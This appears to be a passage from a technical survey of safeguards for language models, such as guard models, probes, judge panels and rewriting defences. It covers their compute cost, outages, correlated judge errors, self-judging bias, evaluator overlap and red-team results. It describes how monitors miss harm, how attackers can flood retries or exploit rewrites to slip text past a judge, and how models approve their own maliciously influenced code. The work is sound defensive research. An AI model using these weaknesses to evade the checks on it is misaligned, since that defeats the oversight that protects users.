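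Delays also grow quickly once a server passes its limit. *Bench360* (2025) tested language models without guards, using 8 to 64 simulated users. On Nvidia's A10 and L4 chips, the server typically reached its limit between 16 and 32 users. The larger A30 could still handle 64 with the serving software vLLM.

A guard that shares the target model's chip brings that limit closer. In a simple queue that handles one request at a time, average response time is proportional to s / (1 − ρ), where s is the work per request and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. If a guard adds 5% to the work per request, response time rises by about a tenth on a server that was busy half the time and nearly doubles on one that was busy 90% of the time. Real servers process requests in batches, so the numbers will differ, but a small compute overhead can still cause a long delay at peak hours.

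Several papers from 2026 tested guards on serving software built for many users:

- *PGuard* (2026) describes a streaming guard for models that take images and text. With eight simultaneous requests on the serving software SGLang, one version reduced output per second by at most 1.73% and another by at most 2.26%. The guard's weights took between 0.03 and 0.41 GiB per chip.
- *Trust The Typical* (2026) builds a guard into vLLM itself. This avoids sending text to a separate program and brings each check below a millisecond. The paper calls the effect on generation negligible on an H200 chip, even with frequent checks.
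- *Persona Guardrail* (2026) tested a separate guard model at 5 to 50 queries per second. The median check took between 19 and 25 milliseconds, and nine out of ten finished within 57 to 61.

These results support the account above. The guards are small or add little to the target model's work. The *Persona Guardrail* model returns only one token per check and reuses the cache for the instructions that every request shares. But each team tested its own method, and eight requests at a time is a light load for a commercial service.

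The *Persona Guardrail* timings also leave out the network and the rest of the application. The system rejects any prompt over 4,096 tokens before it reaches the chip, which affects 2.1% of production traffic. The timings are short partly because they exclude these prompts, which are the slowest cases.

At 50 milliseconds per token, a model writes 20 tokens a second, so a check every 20 tokens means one query per user per second. The rate of 50 queries per second would then cover 50 users receiving replies at once, but only two or three users if the check ran after every token.

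### Average and worst case

Running costs can be very different for an ordinary user and under attack. The next table applies the formula to the 100-token prompt and 400-token reply, counting an undefended exchange as 1. The figures are calculated rather than measured and leave out the judges' standing instructions.

| Design | Harmless request | Harmful request | What happens to the harmful request |
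|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check every 32 tokens | 1.4 | 0.3 | The first check fails and the software sends a fixed refusal |
| SafeDecoding | 1.2 | 0.5 | The model writes a 50-token refusal |
| Streaming guard as large as the target | 2.0 | 0.7 | The guard stops the reply after 18% |
| Reset token | 1.0 | 1.8 | The model resets after 400 tokens and writes 400 more |
| CARE with a cached guard | 2.9 | 4.0 | Five rewrites of 40 tokens all fail |
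| Three checkers, unlimited retries | 6.3 | About 300 | 99% of drafts are harmful |

The last row is for the three independent checkers from the earlier example, assuming each is as large as the target model and writes 100 tokens of reasoning. RAIN is missing because Li and colleagues don't report how many rounds its searches took.

Designs that stop the reply use the least computation when they catch something. A guard as large as the target model doubles the computation for a harmless reply, but a harmful reply that it stops early takes less computation than an undefended one. Designs that try again do more work when they catch something, so they add little computation for honest users beyond the checking itself, but an attacker can trigger the extra work on purpose.

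CARE and cascades limit how much extra computation an attacker can cause, but a panel that retries until a draft passes has no limit unless the operator sets one.

Measurements partly confirm both patterns. Refusals and blocked prompts saved time in the tests by Long and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, while the tests of SentGuard's early stops measured only the tokens saved. By contrast, the reset token and SelfDefend both added more delay on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. The attacks in these tests were meant to obtain harmful text, and a prompt written to use as much computation as possible could use more than they did.

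The effect on the whole service depends on how common such prompts are. Suppose a defence adds 1% to the computation for an ordinary request and 300% for one that triggers every retry. If one request in a hundred triggers every retry, the average overhead is 4%. If an attacker floods the service until one in five does, the average rises to 61%, and the operator needs enough spare capacity to handle the extra load or has to turn users away.

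## How far each defence depends on its judge

All these defences act on a judge's verdict, so harmful text that the judge can't detect can reach the user however well the rest of the system works. The choice of judge also determines what the operator has to train, run and keep up to date.

### What each kind of judge needs

| Judge | Examples | Training | Extra models to run | Access to the target model | When the target model changes |
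|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, unchanged | RAIN, progressive self-reflection | None | None, or a small helper | Control of decoding | The judge changes with it |
| Target model, retrained | Reset token | Thousands of paired replies | None | Weights | Retrain |
| Tuned copy | SafeDecoding | Up to 72 refusals | A small set of extra weights | Token probabilities | Train a new copy |
| Separate guard | CARE, SentGuard | Many labelled texts | One language model | Text, and control of decoding to rewind | Keep the guard, test it again |
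| Panel | Voting panel, AutoDefense | Usually none | Several calls per reply | Finished text | Keep the panel, test it again |
| Probe | Anthropic's and Google's probes | Labelled texts run through the target model | Almost nothing | Internal activations | Retrain |

A separate guard is the easiest judge to update. An operator who learns of a new attack can retrain the guard without changing the target model, and one guard can serve several target models. If an unchanged target model judges its own output, the operator can only reword the question or wait for the model's next version.

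The operator still has to test a guard on each new target model, because guards are sensitive to style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the text could raise the share of harmful outputs a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

A probe takes little computation, but a linear one can only add up weighted activations. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add terms for combinations of activations:

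score = w₀ + w·z + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·z)² + …

Here z is the list of activations, averaged over the prompt, and training sets the other numbers. The software computes the linear part first, then adds further terms one at a time, but only while the estimated probability of harm stays in an uncertain middle range. On some models, this method was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe for particular kinds of harmful prompt. The operator gets a second check without running a second language model, though both checks rely on the same activations.

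### When the judge is slow or unavailable

The reset token and the probe run as part of the target model, so they can't go offline separately. A separate guard or panel can fail while the target model keeps writing, and the operator then has to either release the text unscreened or block everything.

A guard that is unavailable 0.1% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month. If the operator releases text unscreened during those minutes, only the target model's own training protects against harmful output. Blocking the text instead makes 0.1% of all requests fail, twice the 0.05% that Anthropic's final system would have refused in its trial. Outages could therefore block more harmless requests than the classifier's mistakes do.

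If a guard fails, blocking the output makes sense when the guard screens for weapons instructions, but releasing it may be acceptable when the concern is rude language. If the second stage of a cascade fails, intermediate options are to use the probe alone with a stricter threshold or to have a less capable model answer, as happens with flagged requests to Fable 5.

A slow judge causes a milder form of the same problem. At 20 tokens per second, a guard that runs two seconds behind lets the user read 40 unchecked tokens, unless the software holds them back. A panel can also keep running after one of its checkers fails. In the earlier example with three independent checkers, losing one would raise the share of bad drafts that pass from 0.8% to 4%.

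Software faults can have the same effect as an outage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that infrastructure bugs sometimes worked as jailbreaks during development and human testing, and recommends testing the system end to end.

### Whether a model can judge itself

A model that never learned that a request is dangerous will probably neither refuse it nor flag its own answer. *Prefix Probing* (2025) similarly argues that a target model's ability to recognise harm limits detectors that use its responses or activations. RAIN's results fit this, since self-evaluation was near chance on the smallest models and 98% accurate on the largest LLaMA-2.

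Recognising harm can be easier than avoiding it. In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) made 500 jailbreak prompts with ReNeLLM. Qwen2.5-72B labelled all of them harmful when asked to judge them, but resisted only 21% when asked to answer them. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) found a similar gap in most of the open models it tested. The models gave more attention to the harmful words in a prompt when judging it than when answering it.

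A model that labelled every prompt harmful would also score 100%, so the figure doesn't show that Qwen judges well. Ding and colleagues' results for two smaller models under four kinds of jailbreak are more useful. The table combines the attack success rates with the counts of inconsistent behaviour.

| Model's verdict on the request | Model's reply | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
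| Harmful | Harmful | 21% | 62% |
| Harmful | Safe | 51% | 13% |
| Safe | Harmful | 13% | 19% |
| Safe | Safe | 15% | 6% |

If the software had refused every request that the model itself labelled harmful, it would have stopped most of the successful attacks, cutting the attack success rate from 34% to 13% on Llama and from 81% to 19% on Qwen.

The table also gives some support to the argument about blind spots. Llama gave a harmful reply to 46% of the attacks it failed to recognise and 29% of those it recognised, so its failures to recognise attacks and to resist them tended to coincide. Qwen's did not, since it gave a harmful reply to 76% of the attacks it failed to recognise and 83% of those it recognised. But the models were judging requests in this test, and most self-checking defences ask a model to judge its own reply.

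Models are more lenient towards text they have just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate code and computer actions, either in a new conversation or as a continuation of the one that produced them. In one test, the models rated their own code. In a new conversation, they rated working code above faulty code 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they were asked in the next turn and 89% when they rated the code in the same turn. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code they had written under the influence of a malicious hidden instruction.

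Telling a model that it had written the text made little difference, so the bias comes mainly from where the text appears. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce it. The bias was also weaker or absent for text written by another model or a person, so a test on a fixed set of examples can overstate how well a model judges its own output in use.

For its self-check, RAIN copies the conversation into a new prompt, which is closer to the condition in which models judged well. Progressive self-reflection can put its question straight after the unfinished reply. The software can then reuse the cache, but the model judges text in its own current turn. The arrangement that needs less computation is therefore probably more biased, although Khullar and colleagues did not test half-written answers to harmful questions.

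Ri and colleagues retested progressive self-reflection and found that no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Their retest also suggests that asking a model to check itself more often isn't enough. They counted how often a model's written thinking switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. With the checks, Phi-4-Reasoning refused more often but reconsidered less, with the switches that significantly affected its final decision falling from 0.14 to 0.01 per reply.

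In one direct comparison, TrajGuard stopped more DeepInception attacks when an outside guard model made the judgement than when the target model did. But the guard had been trained on similar attacks, and an operator can't give the target model that training without changing it.

### Whether judges make different mistakes

A second judge helps only if it catches harm that the first one misses. If each judge misses a share m of harmful texts and their errors have correlation φ, the share that both miss is

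m² + φ·m(1 − m)

If two judges each miss 5% of harmful texts (m = 5%) and their errors are unrelated, 0.25% of harmful texts get past both. If the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.5, 2.6% get past both. At φ = 1 the judges miss the same texts, so the second adds nothing.

Cunningham and colleagues measured this overlap for three classifiers: a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, an external classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and another external classifier about a third of that size. Each scored about 7,000 exchanges from human attacks. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the exchanges by each classifier's score and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which, without ties, is

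rₛ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an exchange's two ranks and n is the number of exchanges. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. If one classifier ranks four exchanges 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, then rₛ is 0.6.

The probe was less correlated with the Haiku-based classifier than the two external classifiers were with each other. The external classifiers' mistakes overlap more, perhaps because both read the text, while the probe reads the target model's activations.

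To measure how pairing classifiers affected robustness, the researchers averaged each pair's scores and set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together had the lowest attack success rate, well below either alone. Pairing the two external classifiers helped only modestly, although it took more computation. When the probe decided which exchanges to pass to the Haiku-based classifier, the two together beat that classifier alone with about a hundredth of the computation.

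The combined attack success rate is better evidence than the rank correlation. The correlation covers all 7,000 exchanges, but the probe missed only about 100 of them, and two classifiers could rank most exchanges differently and still miss the same 100. Choosing each pair's weights on the test data made the combined results look better than they should. Equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, so this probably had little effect on the main finding.

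Using two kinds of judge doesn't always help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and specialised decision models grade text against written criteria. The two kinds made correlated errors, and combining them in a cascade gained little.

Panels of language models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, choose the better of two replies. They converted the average error correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

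effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

With n = 10 and φ = 0.206, the ten judges carry about as much independent evidence as 3.5.

More capable judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on a general test, with an error correlation of 0.56. By the formula for two judges, a pair of them would both be wrong on about 4.8% of questions, 7.4 times the 0.64% expected if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues report a similar ratio of 7.7. On a safety dataset the correlation was 0.60, and the majority verdict was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the 71% average for a single judge.

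Using judges from different companies gives little protection against shared errors. On the general test, frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. A frontier model and a small open model shared far fewer, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the accuracy of the majority vote on the safety data from 67.3% to 71.3%, but on the general test the three frontier models from different companies did better without small models.

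*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, panels of the best available models will lose some of their value.

### How a judge's mistakes spread

The effect of a false alarm depends on the defence. In the first stage of a cascade, it only uses extra computation. In CARE, the user waits for another 40 tokens and gets a rewritten passage, while a guard with a veto refuses a harmless request. A miss usually lets the whole reply through. A streaming guard gets more chances to catch the harm as the reply grows, but it may keep making the same mistake.

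As with the voting panels, letting either of two judges refuse a request reduces misses but increases false alarms. Requiring both to refuse has the opposite effect.

Rewinding can let more harmful text through, because each rewrite gives the judge another chance to miss it. Suppose a judge misses 10% of harmful passages, never flags a harmless one, and makes each mistake independently. If the software refuses after the first flag, 10% of harmful passages reach the user. Suppose instead that it allows five rewrites before refusing, and each rewrite has an 18% chance of being harmless, the rate estimated earlier for CARE's self-critique. Of the cases that start with a harmful passage, 48% then end in a harmless reply, 20% in a refusal, and 32% in harmful text that the judge has missed. In practice, a judge that catches a passage will often catch a similar rewrite, so the real share of missed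 harmful text should be lower.

### When the judge also scores the results

If the same guard scored the finished replies in that example, it would count none of the 32% as harmful, because it would give the same text the same verdict. Several of the published results have some version of this problem:

| Defence | Judge during generation or training | Scorer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIN | Target model | GPT-4, with a check by ten people | None |
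| Reset token | Llama Guard 2 selected training examples | Llama Guard 2 | Same model |
| CARE | HarmBench classifier | HarmBench classifier | Same model |
| SafeDecoding | GPT-4 selected the expert's training examples | Refusal phrases and GPT-4 | GPT-4 in both |
| SEAT | Retrained small Llama Guard | Another small Llama Guard, and a Qwen model | Related models |
| Progressive self-reflection, retest | Target model | Four guard models | Two guards related to tested models |

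A scorer that is only related to the judge can also make a defence look better than it is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to mark other models' answers to questions with known solutions. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. Likewise, if two guards miss the same harmful outputs, using one to score the other would count those outputs as safe.

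Even a scorer unrelated to the defence can be badly wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs that StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, had classed as harmful, and found only 22% of them harmful. Four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier that CARE uses, did on average only slightly better than a coin flip. The sample leaves out everything StrongREJECT classed as safe, including most plain refusals, so these figures apply to difficult cases and don't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed.

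Some of the error came from attacks that generate many replies and keep the one a judge rates most harmful, which favours harmless replies that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. A defence that rewrites a passage until its judge approves instead favours harmful passages that the judge fails to catch.

The wording that a defence adds can also affect the judge's score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that an apology at the start of a text could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. CARE's self-critique puts an apology into the reply, so it is especially important that people check its results.

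*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared the HarmBench classifier with StrongREJECT on 5.3 million outputs and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. It recommends that people check a sample of verdicts, for example 100, for every new attack or defence. This would expose a very poor judge but couldn't confirm a small difference such as CARE's 4.53% against 5.79%. Even if people found no harm in 100 approved replies, the true share of harmful replies among those approved could still be as high as 3%.

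### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Attackers who adapt to a known judge have defeated many published defences, so results on a fixed set of attacks are an upper bound on protection. This also applies to the comparison of probes and external classifiers, which used 7,000 recorded exchanges, so the attackers couldn't adapt to each combination. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases, and recommend having people attack the system regularly.

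The argument for using these defences with an imperfect judge is that several layers, retrained regularly, can make a successful attack take more time and skill than most attackers have. Human tests of Anthropic's classifiers give some support for this. Testers found four jailbreaks against the separate input and output classifiers that got answers to all eight questions at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. These took an average of 27 hours, by the testers' own estimates. Testers found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the final system in about 1,736 hours, although one tester found a less complete attack after 30 hours.

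These numbers are small and come from tests that weren't identical. The hours also measure the effort of people working for a reward of at most $35,000, and a well-funded group could spend more.

Retraining can make attacks even harder, because the operator can add each successful attack to the judge's training data and the attacker then has to find another. Extra layers add much less difficulty if they are copies of one model. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, two judges that differed only in the random seed used for training made errors that correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.
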